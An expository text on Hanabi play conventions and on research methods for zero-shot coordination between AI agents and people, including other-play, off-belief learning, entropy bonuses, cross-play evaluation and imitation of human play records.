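*Intro to Referential Sieve* describes a set of conventions, invented in August 2021 by a player known as timotree, that is incompatible with the H-Group's. Players discard their newest card by default. A colour hint means the partner should play the card just to the left of the touched one, and a number hint means they should discard the card just to the right of it. Neither group's rules name a colour, so both sets of conventions treat the colours alike.

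Suppose Alice follows the H-Group conventions and Bob follows Referential Sieve. Her blue hint touches slots 3 and 4, so for Bob it could point to slot 2 or slot 3. Under his system, he chooses the one closer to his chop. His chop is now slot 1, so he plays the green 4 from slot 2 and the team loses a life. If Alice gives no hint, he discards the red 3.

Players who agree on most rules can still differ on one. Malo77, in the forum thread *Chop focus or no?*, reports that the mainstream convention for three or more players on Board Game Arena, another website, doesn't give the chop priority as the focus. Under that convention, Cathy's blue hint after the 5 hint would have been about slot 3, and Bob would have played the blue 1 safely.

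| Question | H-Group | Another answer that treats colours alike |
|---|---|---|
| Which card does a player discard by default? | The oldest untouched card | The newest untouched card |
| Which of several new cards is a hint about? | The chop if touched, otherwise the leftmost | The leftmost in either case |
| Which card does a "play" hint tell the partner to play? | The card it is about | The card to its left |
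| How does a player save a partner's chop? | By hinting the chop itself | By giving the partner something else to do |
| Which untouched card does a finesse call for? | The leftmost | The second from the left |

Symmetry can't settle conventions such as whether to discard the oldest or the newest card by default. New cards always enter the hand at the same end, so no relabelling of the game exchanges the oldest card with the newest. Both defaults are therefore equivariant, as repeating and switching were in the two-lever game. Each also makes sense if both players follow it. Under the H-Group's rule of discarding the oldest card, partners have had the most chances to save that card, so if they haven't, it is probably expendable. Under Referential Sieve's rule of discarding the newest, a partner who wants to protect that card gives its holder another task, so cards that stay in the hand are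 probably worth keeping. Neither inference holds if the players use different rules.

Players can also send messages by departing from some defaults. Although "play" hints usually refer to the leftmost card, the H-Group plays 1s from the starting hand from oldest to newest. Skipping one signals that the next player should keep their chop. An agent that played its 1s in some other order, perhaps because all the 1s were equally playable, would send that message unintentionally.

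### Measuring how far plays beat their literal odds

The Hanab Live logs can also be used to measure how much such conventions contribute. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) does this with the convention gap, a measure Fukushima had introduced with other colleagues. For each card played, a program calculates the exact probability that the play fails, using only the literal content of the hints on the player's hand and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed, in percentage points.

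In the example of Bob's blue 1, if Bob can't see any other blue cards, the card in slot 3 is equally likely to be any of the ten blue cards in the deck. Three of those are 1s, so the play has a literal failure probability of 70%. If players made ten such plays and one failed, the gap would be 70 − 10 = 60 percentage points. When a player already knows exactly what a card is, the gap is zero.

The first corpus has 425 two-player games with 9,017 plays by 155 people, after the researchers removed bots and unfinished games. They compared these people with agents trained by off-belief learning, which interpret past actions as if a fixed reference policy had produced them. At level 1 the reference policy acts at random, and each later level uses the policy from the level below, so higher levels leave more room for conventions. The gap was +1.57 points at level 1 and rose to +21.68 at level 5.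 For people it was +26.16, with a 95% interval from 24.05 to 28.28.

A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Level 5 agents averaged 24.16 points out of 25, while the people averaged 18.52. An agent that mostly plays cards it has already identified will have a small gap regardless of its score.

A second collection of 1,858 games, gathered by other researchers from the same site, gave a gap of +27.62. It includes only games that scored at least 13 and in which the team didn't lose all its lives. Leaving out games with many failed plays raises the gap. The pattern across situations was nearly the same as in the first collection, with a correlation of 0.97. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on how Fukushima and Puphal collected their games. It is weaker evidence that other people play this way, because both collections come from one community and the records don't identify the players.

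A partner who tends to hint playable cards can also produce a positive gap without an agreed code, because the calculation ignores why the partner chose a hint. This probably happened when agents of levels 2 to 5 played with a level 1 agent. Their gaps were still between +8.4 and +9.0, although level 1 learns to read hints only literally. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that its hints tend to mark playable cards, but some don't. When a level 5 agent played a card right after a colour hint from level 1 had touched it, the play failed 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% when the hint came from a copy of itself.

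### Where people and agents differ

The gap depends heavily on the situation. Each table cell shows the share of all plays, followed by the gap in points. The last two rows overlap with the three above them.

| The player plays a card that... | Level 5 agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| a colour hint has just touched | 40.4%, +40.3 | 29.0%, +40.9 |
| a number hint has just touched | 24.3%, +11.9 | 24.5%, +20.1 |
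| a hint touched earlier | 33.7%, +6.4 | 41.1%, +16.8 |
| no hint has touched (newest card) | 0.8%, +23.5 | 2.9%, +48.8 |
| no hint has touched (older card) | 0.7%, +18.3 | 2.5%, +43.2 |
| a colour hint has just passed over, touching another | 0.28%, +13.7 | 2.64%, +61.3 |
| a number hint has just passed over, touching another | 0.19%, +10.3 | 1.33%, +41.1 |

The first row accounts for about three quarters of level 5's total gap. Level 5 agents learned, without records of human play, to treat a colour hint as "play this", which is also what it usually means to the H-Group. The agents and people agree closely here, and their shared convention treats all colours alike.

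Fukushima and Puphal compared people with agents at each level across 21 finer kinds of situation, then set aside the 11 in which people's gap exceeded that of every level. In the other ten, the average distance between people's gaps and the agents' fell from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2. People were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. The estimate favours level 5 by 2.4 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 3.5, so a modest difference is possible. Level 2 agents already share much of what is common to both groups, but agents do not steadily approach people's remaining advantage as their level rises.

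Fukushima and Puphal attribute that advantage to indirect reference, shown in the last two rows of the table. Their clearest case is 193 plays in which someone played a card that no hint had touched, right after a colour hint to a different card. Based on the literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 rarely makes such plays and gains little from them.

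These plays have the largest gaps, but they make up only 4% of people's plays. Their share multiplied by their gap adds about 2.2 points to people's total and less than 0.1 to level 5's. This accounts for a little under half of the 4.5-point difference between the totals. People also gain more from cards that a hint touched earlier, and level 5 gains more from playing right after a colour hint. People and agents therefore differ most in kind in their use of indirect reference, but this doesn't explain the whole difference between their totals.

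Fukushima and Puphal identify the 193 plays as finesses, which is doubtful because these are two-player games. If Alice hints red to Bob, she touches every red card in his hand, so a card she hasn't touched can't be the missing red 3. A colour hint in Referential Sieve would produce this kind of play, as would the H-Group's Trash Push, in which a hint about a useless card on the chop means the player should play the card to its left. The logs may therefore contain plays from several convention systems.

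A number hint can start a finesse within one hand, since hinting 4 touches Bob's red 4 but not his red 3. Players call this a self-finesse, and H-Group's *Level 2 Challenge Questions* rule it out whenever the hint could be an ordinary "play" hint. In any of these systems, the player has to know which untouched card the hint refers to, which the rules of the game don't determine.

The agents may lack such hints because of how they learn. An agent trained with off-belief learning interprets a hint as if the reference policy had given it, so a hint about one card may carry little information about another. Fukushima and Puphal offer this as one interpretation but have not tested it by training a different kind of agent.

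### Blocking the agents' conventions

The researchers tested how much the agents depend on their conventions. When a level 5 agent was about to make a chosen kind of play, they removed that play from its options, and the agent took its next best action. Blocking any common play disturbs a game, so they also blocked random plays equally often and compared the losses over the same 1,000 decks.

When the researchers blocked every play made right after a colour hint touched the card, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later, and these still rarely failed, so the hint had kept its meaning and the agents had only lost time. When the researchers instead stopped the agents from ever playing a card on colour hints alone, the score fell by 5.77 points and the gap shrank to +3.5.

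Narrower blocks lowered scores surprisingly little. The kind of play that contributed most to the gap made up 12.6% of all plays, but blocking it lowered the score by only 0.39 points, and random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27. The reductions from blocking each of the top eight kinds separately add up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. This fits the explanation that the agents can convey much the same message in several ways, so they can still use the others when one is blocked. The agents might have lost fewer points if they had been able to retrain. Fukushima and Puphal couldn't run the test on indirect reference because no level uses it often enough.

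### Players who were taught

The people in these records mostly didn't have to find a convention with their partner. In the first corpus, pairs who met only once, and whose members each appeared in at most two games, still had a gap of +22.1, compared with +26.6 for pairs with five or more games together. In the first five turns, people's gap was +18.3, compared with +6.8 for level 5. These results are what we would expect if players arrive with a system they have learned elsewhere, and we can infer little from them about how beginners would play with each other.

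Some of these ideas occur to people without a manual. vEnhance (2023, *The depth of Hanabi*) recalls that friends at a summer mathematics camp played their cards from left to right and already used some form of finesse. They also took a hint to mean that every touched card was playable, whereas an H-Group player would normally play only the focus.

The H-Group's documentation is only loosely linked to the logs, because the H-Group generally plays with three to five people and keeps separate advice for two. Fukushima and Puphal's categories also pool the five colours, so their results can't show whether players treat the colours as evenly as the written rules do. Computing the gap separately for each hint colour in the same logs would test this.

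## Tests of agents with other agents

Most of the people in the Hanab Live logs already knew a system of conventions before they played. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs and measures how well they coordinate using only what they learned in training. Most of these tests use two-player Hanabi.

### Relabelling the colours in training

Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi by adding its random relabelling of the colours to an existing self-play method. They ran the method with and without the relabelling, and with and without an auxiliary task in which the agent learns to predict whether a card is playable, can be discarded, or is still unknown. For each of the four combinations, they trained twelve agents, three with each of four network designs, and paired them with one another. The average scores count a game as zero if the team loses all its lives.

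| Training | With its own copy | With the other eleven | The same, leaving out the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| Self-play and auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| Other-play and auxiliary task | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Relabelling raised cross-play scores by nearly 13 points and barely lowered self-play scores. But the auxiliary task, which has nothing to do with symmetry, raised cross-play scores by 15 points on its own. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on literal information and confident predictions. If so, much of the original failure came from codes and guesses that would have caused trouble even if Hanabi had no colour symmetry.

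The last column shows how uneven the results were. Leaving out one of the twelve agents removes a sixth of the pairings, so the worst agent trained by other-play alone must have averaged only about half a point with the others. With the auxiliary task added, the worst agent averaged about 20 points.

Some of these failures come from private codes. The best agent trained by other-play alone did worst when paired with the agent that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Hu and colleagues played with an other-play agent themselves, and it tended to use colour hints to protect a card or to narrow down a number hint that followed.

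Agents with the smallest networks coordinated almost perfectly with one another, but scores fell as the networks grew and different strategies emerged. Larger networks can presumably learn more elaborate codes, and relabelling rules out only codes that depend on which colour is which.

### Averaging over relabellings when the agent plays

Other-play rewards agents for being equivariant but doesn't guarantee that they will be. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built the symmetry into the network itself. For each decision, their method does the following:

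1. It relabels the colours in everything the agent has observed.
2. It runs the network on the relabelled history.
3. It translates the output back. If the relabelling turned red into blue, a high value for hinting blue counts towards hinting red.
4. It repeats this for every relabelling in a chosen set and averages the results.

Suppose that after a red hint a network values playing the newest card at 20 and discarding it at 14, and that after a blue hint in an otherwise identical position the values are 13 and 18. The agent plays the card after red and discards it after blue. Averaging these values over the swap of red and blue makes playing worth 16.5 and discarding 16 after either hint, so the agent now plays the card in both cases, though it prefers playing only slightly.

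The set of relabellings must be a group, meaning that combining any two gives a relabelling in the set, and each can be undone by one in the set. Otherwise the averaged policy might not be equivariant. All 120 permutations of the colours form a group, but using them means running the network 120 times for every move. Muglich and colleagues used groups of five and ten instead. If the colours are spaced evenly around a circle, the group of five contains the rotations and the group of ten adds the mirror images.

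These smaller groups can leave some colour codes in place. Suppose hinting a colour next to the previous one on the circle means "discard". Rotations and mirror images preserve which colours are neighbours, so this code would survive averaging over the group of ten but not over all 120 permutations.

Agents trained and averaged with the group of ten scored 16.08 in cross-play, against 15.32 for the earlier other-play agents, which had trained with all 120. The gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the two scores. With the group of five, the score was 15.45. The group-of-ten agents lost all their lives in 19.7% of games, compared with 30.8% for the earlier agents.

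The averaging also works on an agent that has already finished training. Muglich and colleagues applied it to four kinds of agent, with these results for the group of ten:

| How the agents were trained | Cross-play before | Cross-play after | Games lost before | Games lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, as in the first table | 2.52 | 3.61 | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| Independent Q-learning, a simpler kind of self-play | 10.53 | 13.62 | 39.4% | 33.3% |
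| Other-play | 15.32 | 16.48 | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 23.77 | 23.89 | 0.56% | 0.22% |

Averaging doesn't change a policy that is already equivariant. The other-play agents improved with averaging, so their training had not made them fully equivariant. They still scored more than seven points less with one another than with their own copies, mostly because they lost all their lives in some games. In the other games, they averaged about 22 points.

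### Rewarding randomness

Forkel and colleagues kept the game and the network the same and changed one setting in a standard training algorithm, the size of the bonus for acting randomly. They proved that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same equivariant policy. The intuition is that if the bonus were the only reward, every run would end at the policy that acts completely at random. Adding the game's rewards shifts that end point but doesn't create a second one, as long as the bonus is large enough.

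The proof applies to training that follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps, with a separate table entry for every situation. Real training uses neural networks and noisy estimates of that direction. An earlier version of the theorem also covered noisy steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, though they still expect it to be true.

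The bonus must reward only the randomness of the agent's current choice. Suppose that agents who match on A or B in the earlier three-option game then enter a second round with ten meaningless actions. If the bonus also counted future randomness, agents would have an extra reason to agree on A or B, because the second round gives them more chances to be random. Raising the bonus would then strengthen the incentive to make the arbitrary choice it was supposed to prevent.

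Because the trained policy is quite random, Forkel and colleagues have each agent always take its most probable action after training. The table compares a weak bonus (0.01) with a strong one (0.05, or 0.08 with five players) for the same type of network.

| Players | Weak bonus, own copy | Weak bonus, other runs | Strong bonus, own copy | Strong bonus, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
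| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A second network design reached 24.46 in cross-play with two players and 23.59 with five. Some decks make a perfect score impossible, so the two-player score has little room to improve.

The method can fail in a variant of the pet game where a correct guess earns 10 points for either animal and a wrong guess still loses 10. When showing Bob the pet takes away 3 points, a strong enough bonus leads Alice to show it, and the agents earn 7 in total. When it takes away 8, showing the pet would still earn 2 in total, but the agents learn to end the game for 1.

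Bob also acts randomly during training, so he can guess wrong even when he sees the animal. If he always guesses, showing him the pet at a penalty of 8 points is better than ending the game only if he is right more than 95% of the time. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold falls to 70%. A weaker bonus would make Bob reliable enough, but the agents would then go back to using the light as a private code.

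### Reading hints as if a fixed policy had given them

Off-belief learning doesn't use symmetries at all. It controls what an agent may infer from a partner's actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train an agent for Hanabi as follows:

1. They choose a reference policy. For the first level, it picks every move at random.
2. They train a separate network to predict the player's own cards from what the player has seen, assuming that all past moves came from the reference policy.
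3. When the learning agent considers a move, the program draws a hand from this prediction and substitutes it for the agent's real hand. It then plays out the move and the partner's reply, with the partner following the policy now being learned.
4. They adjust the agent towards moves that do well in these imagined continuations, and repeat until its policy settles.
5. They use the result as the reference policy for the next level and start again.

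The agent therefore expects sensible play in the future but treats past moves as if the reference policy had produced them. If one agent tries to use a blue hint to mean "play your fifth card", the program draws a hand for its partner as if the hint had been random, so the fifth card is no more likely to be playable than before. Playing it does badly, so the partner learns not to, and the code is useless. The partner can still use the hint's literal content, because even a random player must tell the truth about which cards are blue. Agents therefore learn to give hints whose literal content will help.

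Hu and colleagues prove that each reference policy leads to exactly one learned policy. The beliefs are fixed in advance, so the value of each move in the last turn doesn't depend on any convention. These values determine the choice in the last turn, which determines the values in the turn before, and so on back to the start. The policy also gives equally good moves equal probability, so it never breaks a tie arbitrarily.

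The argument applies only when players move in turn. When they move at the same time in a one-step game, such as the lever game, the method is the same as self-play and can settle on any of the full-reward levers. The researchers therefore put the moves in order and hide the first from the second player. With the ten levers, the second player then believes that the first pulled one at random, so each full-reward lever is worth 0.1 and the odd one 0.09. Both players choose among the nine full-reward levers and match one time in nine. Cognitive hierarchy theory gives the same result when its unreflective player chooses at random, and again nobody pulls the 0.9 lever.

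### From literal hints to conventions

At level 1, Bob would take the blue hint from the earlier example literally and estimate a 30% chance that his card is playable.

At level 2, Bob reads the hint as if a level 1 agent had given it. If such an agent gives this hint three times as often when the card is playable as when it isn't, the chance that the card is playable rises to 9/16, or about 56%. If level 2 agents give it nine times as often for playable cards, a level 3 agent puts the chance at 27/34, or about 79%. These ratios are invented, but they show how a convention can grow from the literal meaning of a hint without any arbitrary choice. Each level adds one step of reasoning about why the partner gave the hint.

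Hu and colleagues trained five runs of each level and paired them with one another and with two agents that use different conventions. "Rank Bot", one of five agents they trained by other-play, uses number hints to tell its partner to play a card. "Color Bot" uses colour hints in roughly the same way, which the researchers encouraged by rewarding colour hints early in training.

| Agent | Own copy | Other runs | Rank Bot | Color Bot |
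|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

The score of 20.92 shows how well a team can do in Hanabi without any conventions. Level 1 agents knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. For about another 28%, they knew only the number, and in the cases that Hu and colleagues inspected, the card was safe to play whatever its colour.

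The cross-play score in the other-play row is high because the runs consistently settled on using numbers to mean "play". Other-play gives no reason to prefer this convention to using colours to mean "play", since both treat the five colours alike. Something in the training procedure may have led the runs to the same choice. When paired with an agent that had settled on colours, they scored 4.05.

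### What each method takes away

Symmetry methods remove differences between options that a relabelling can exchange. The first level of off-belief learning removes everything that a player could infer from the partner's choice of action. The two overlap only partly:

| Behaviour | Other-play | Off-belief learning, level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A red hint means "discard your first card" | Removes it | Removes it |
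| Any colour hint means "play your fifth card" | Can leave it in place | Removes it |
| A hint usually means that the card is playable | Can leave it in place | Removes it, though later levels can learn it |
| Pulling the 0.9 lever because it is the odd one out | Finds it | Misses it |

The third row is the inference that beginners make in their first game. Agents score lower without it, even when they play with each other, which is why later levels score higher.

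Muglich and colleagues found a result similar to the last row in a two-round version of Crawford and Haller's repeated game with three levers. Other-play learns to switch to the unused lever after a mismatch. The turn-based form of off-belief learning doesn't, because a player who assumes that the partner's moves are random has no reason to expect the partner to switch to that lever.

Off-belief learning wouldn't teach an agent to pull the red lever either, because the agent assumes its partner chose at random and so was equally likely to have pulled any lever.

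### Relabellings learned from experience

Muglich and colleagues also tested expected return symmetries, which swap whole ways of playing that earn the same score on average. They compared three groups of five agents in Hanabi. One group trained with plain self-play, one with other-play using all 120 colour permutations, and one with other-play using a set of 11 relabellings that each agent's designer had learned independently.

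| Training | Own copy | Other agents, average | Other agents, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-play, 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The low median for self-play suggests that most pairs scored almost nothing and a few happened to be compatible. Other-play with the colour permutations scored much lower here than the 15.32 or 21.77 it reached in the earlier experiments. Those experiments used a different underlying training algorithm, and the choice of algorithm evidently matters as much as the relabelling.

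Muglich and colleagues then averaged the second group's policies over all 120 permutations. This made the policies treat the colours exactly alike, but the median rose only from 8.14 to 8.70. Most of the remaining failures must therefore have come from conventions that don't depend on particular colours.

The learned relabellings helped less in Overcooked V2, a game in which agents cook together and don't all have the same information. On the one kitchen layout tested, the cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the score with an agent's own copy fell from about 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores nearly closed, mostly because of that drop. In Hanabi, the same method lowered the score with an agent's own copy by only 0.3 points.

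### A game where the ranking reverses

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, turned the cooperative card game Yokai into a new test because cross-play in Hanabi was nearly perfect. In the smallest version, two players must arrange nine face-down cards in three colours so that each colour forms a connected group. On each turn, a player looks at two cards privately, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up. Hint cards show one or more colours, and players may place them on cards of a different colour, so hints can be false.

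A player can also end the game at the start of a turn. If the cards are sorted, the team earns 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each hint card revealed but not placed, and 1 for each correct hint, and loses 1 for each wrong hint. With four hint cards, a team that uses them all correctly earns 4 points, while one that stops with three still face down and one placed correctly earns 16. If the cards aren't sorted, the team's score is zero or slightly negative. Players therefore need to know when they have both learned enough, although neither has seen the whole board.

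The researchers trained twelve agents with each method. They let agents see the colours of cards they had already looked at, to separate coordination from memory.

| Training | Own copy | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Strong bonus for randomness | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-play with colours and rotations | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Other-play with rotations only | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Other-play with colours only | 7.6 | 2.1 |
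| Off-belief learning, level 4 (best in cross-play) | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Five people who played 25 games with one another averaged 5.7 points, more than any method scored in cross-play. Other-play did best in Yokai and off-belief learning did worst, whereas in Hanabi the strong bonus had done best, followed by off-belief learning and then other-play.

The other-play rows show how much the results depend on which symmetries training uses. Relabelling colours covers every symmetry in Hanabi, but on its own here it left agents barely better than self-play. They could still agree, for example, to gather particular groups of cards in fixed parts of the grid. Nearly all the improvement came from rotating the grid at random. Mirroring the grid also leaves the rules unchanged, but Ruhdorfer and colleagues didn't include it, so some conventions about position may have survived.

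The other two methods had different problems. Off-belief learning relies on literal content, and a Yokai hint need not be true. Each turn also has several steps, so the imagined continuations must be longer and training takes a lot of compute. Forkel and colleagues found that the bonus closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in Yokai only when it was so large that the agents could hardly learn.

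This is probably the same problem as in the pet game. Stopping early helps only if a player can trust what the partner's moves imply, and moves that are often random imply little. In the three-player version, agents trained with the bonus ended the game on the first turn. They won the three or four games in a hundred in which the cards happened to be sorted already, and averaged 0.9 points.

### What a high cross-play score measures

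*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that these methods share the premise that agents can coordinate once training suppresses arbitrary conventions. Cross-play among runs of one method tests whether the runs learn compatible policies. It can't show whether training also suppressed conventions that people use, because no partner in the test uses them.

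In Hanabi, too, we can no longer use the score to distinguish the best methods. The strong bonus gives 24.46 in cross-play and 24.49 in self-play, a gap of only 0.03 points. A method that moved its agents much closer to human play might not change either number.

A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't show that agents coordinate well, since agents that choose every move at random do equally badly with their own copies and with one another. A high cross-play score rules out random play, but not a shared bias. If designers started every run of self-play from the same random numbers, the agents would be identical and would do as well in cross-play as in self-play, even if they used private codes. The other-play runs that settled on number hints are a milder case of shared bias.

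Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether runs of a single program are too alike to stand in for agents by different designers. They trained other-play agents for Yokai with 22 versions of the program, which differed in details such as network type and learning rate schedule, and kept the 11 versions whose agents scored at least 5 with copies of themselves. These agents averaged 4.89 with agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from different versions.

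This is reassuring about small programming choices, but all 22 versions used the same training algorithm and came from the same researchers. Agents that favour colour hints in Hanabi, as Color Bot does, would be a harder test, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that other-play agents would do badly with them.

People differ from these agents more than agents trained with different learning rate schedules differ from one another. In the game with the red lever, agents from every successful run of other-play earn 0.9 with one another and nothing with a person who pulls the red lever. Training more runs or rewriting the program would not reveal this failure.

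Hu and colleagues (2020) consider high cross-play necessary, even if not sufficient, for doing well with people. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but high cross-play isn't strictly necessary. If one training run learned the H-Group's conventions and another learned Referential Sieve, the two agents would fail with each other, but each would be a good partner for the people who play its system.

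## Learning human defaults from play records, language and attention

Nobody could tell from the rules of Hanabi that the H-Group or its conventions exist. A method that uses only the rules can rule out some conventions, but choosing among the rest requires information from outside the game. Researchers have taken that information from people's choices, records of play, written instructions, the resemblance between a hint and the object it refers to, and a partner's attention.

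### Predicting which option people choose

Zuckerman and colleagues trained their classifiers on people's choices in three games. In "pick the pile", three identical piles of money lie on a grid of 25 white, yellow and red squares, and players win by picking the same pile. More than 275 people played about 3,000 such games on a website.

A classifier trained on the colour and contents of every square learned little, because 3,000 games cover only a tiny share of the possible boards. Zuckerman and colleagues therefore scored each pile by their focal point rules and trained a second classifier on the scores alone. On one board, the scores were:

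| | Nearness to the player | Rarity of the square's colour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile on a yellow square, three steps away | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pile on a white square, two steps away | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Pile on a white square, three steps away | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

With equal weights, the yellow square wins. If nearness counted three times as much as rarity, the second pile would win 0.78 to 0.75. The classifier learns such weights from people's choices.

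In the other two games, students chose one of five election candidates or one of seven shapes arranged in a row. Across all three games, the classifiers trained on raw descriptions did only 5% to 10% better than guessing. On the "pick the pile" boards where one pile stood out most, the classifiers trained on scores matched people's choices 78% of the time.

The scores also carried over to new boards. Zuckerman and colleagues changed the grid to six by four and replaced the three colours with four black-and-white textures. Without retraining, the classifier that used raw descriptions did no better than guessing, while the one that used scores agreed with people about 62% of the time. A rare texture scores high for the same reason a rare colour does. On a harder task with eight possible meeting places, the classifier that used scores agreed with people 34% of the time, compared with 16% for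 the one that used raw descriptions and 12.5% for guessing.

This approach can mislead if the designer scores the wrong property. The program measured nearness in steps, but some graduate students preferred piles in their own row or column even when those piles were farther away. They worked in robotics, where it's better to avoid turns, and knew that their partners came from the same class. Word order can matter too. When the question was "Heads or Tails?", 23 of 30 people chose heads, but when it was "Tails or Heads?", only 13 of 29 did. A program that doesn't record the order can't learn this difference.

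### Copying human play

Behavioural cloning extends prediction from a single choice to a whole game. A network receives everything a player had seen before a move and gives a probability to each possible move. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the move the person made. This penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 2.3 for 10%, so the network learns to give higher probabilities to the moves people tend to make.

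Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, cloned play from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on Hanab Live. After each pass through the data, the clone played 5,000 games with a copy of itself, and they kept the version with the highest average score.

A clone's errors tend to multiply, because one unusual move can lead to a position the records don't cover. Two-player games in the released part of the data last about 65 moves. If a clone departed from human play on 2% of its moves, 73% of its games with a copy of itself would include at least one departure.

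Records that mix several conventions cause a different problem. If half the players discard their oldest card and half their newest, a clone that can't distinguish the two groups will do each half the time, although no player does. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that their network uses the whole history of a game, so it can detect from an unexpected move that the partner uses a different convention. This helps only after the partner has made such a move.

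The Hanab Live records also reflect conventions that players were taught, as Fukushima and Puphal stress, so a model trained to imitate these players may be bad at predicting what a beginner expects.

A clone can also serve as a training partner. Researchers freeze it and train a second agent, called a best response, to score as well as possible with it. Dizdarević and colleagues credit this method to Carroll and colleagues (2019), who worked with the cooking game Overcooked.

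Suppose a model trained to imitate people in the painted lever game pulls red 60% of the time and the 0.9 lever 20% of the time. An agent trained with this partner earns 0.6 on average by pulling red and 0.18 by pulling the 0.9 lever, so it learns to pull red. The agent must see which lever is red, so its designer can't shuffle the levers worth 1, as other-play does.

The best response depends on the clone being accurate. If the clone always plays its newest card in positions that no record covers, the second agent may learn to bring about those positions and rely on that move, even though a person would probably do something else.

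### A penalty for leaving human play

Dizdarević and colleagues wanted agents that played like people but made fewer mistakes than the clone. They started a new agent with the clone's parameters and trained it by self-play to minimise

(1 − λ) × *L* + λ × *D*.

*L* is the usual training loss, which falls as the agent scores more. *D* is the divergence from the clone, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. In a given situation,

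*D* = Σ *c*(*a*) ln[*c*(*a*)/π(*a*)],

where *c*(*a*) is the probability that the clone takes action *a*, π(*a*) is the agent's probability, and the sum runs over the actions. *D* is zero when the two agree. It grows without limit as the agent's probability for an action that the clone sometimes takes approaches zero.

The coin puzzle shows how λ works. Suppose a match pays 1 point and the clone says heads 60% of the time. Let *L* be minus the agent's average score with its own copy. With λ = 0.01, three possible agents compare as follows:

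| Agent says heads | Score with own copy | *D* | Objective (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.52 | 0 | −0.515 |
| 99% of the time | 0.98 | 1.18 | −0.959 |
| 1% of the time | 0.98 | 2.09 | −0.949 |

Self-play alone does not favour the second agent over the third. The penalty favours heads by 0.92λ, so any positive λ breaks the tie. At λ = 0.01, the best agent says heads 99.8% of the time and scores 0.996 with its copy, just below the maximum of 1. If it always takes its most probable action after training, it scores 1.

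However, a small λ doesn't guarantee that training will find this agent. An agent that already says tails nearly every time loses points if it occasionally says heads, so training keeps it on tails. At λ = 0.01, training leads to heads only if the agent starts by saying heads at least 49.9% of the time. Starting from the clone's parameters solves this problem here, because the clone says heads 60% of the time.

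Another solution is to start with a large λ and then lower it. When λ is above about 0.36, training leads to heads from any starting point. But at that weight the agent says heads only 88% of the time and scores 0.79 with its copy, so the designer then has to lower λ to recover the lost points.

A small λ can also fail when the conventions differ in value. If matching on heads pays 1 and matching on tails pays 1.1, the objective favours tails for agents that name one side 99% of the time, unless λ is above about 0.1. With a person who says heads 60% of the time, the agent that says tails earns about 0.44 and the one that says heads earns about 0.6. The designer must decide how many self-play points to give up to match a human habit, which the self-play score can't determine.

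Hu and others had used a similar penalty in a Hanabi agent that they tried with people in 2022.

### Putting the convention into words

If records are scarce, a person can simply describe the convention. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, use a language model to turn such a description into a prior, meaning a probability for each action before the agent has learned anything about rewards. One version of their method builds on Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the total reward that will follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Their agent picks the action with the highest value of

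estimated reward + λ × ln(prior probability).

If the language model gives one action five times the probability of another and λ is 0.25, the first action gets an advantage of 0.4. The first action is then chosen if the two are otherwise equal in value, but not if the second is worth half a point more.

The first test of the method was a game called Say-Select. Alice can see which of five balls are worth 1 point and which cost 1 point, but Bob can't. On each turn, Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. After Bob takes a ball, it goes back and costs 1 point if he takes it again. People would probably expect Bob to take the ball that Alice names, and to end the game when she repeats a number, since a sensible partner wouldn't send him back to a ball that now costs a point.

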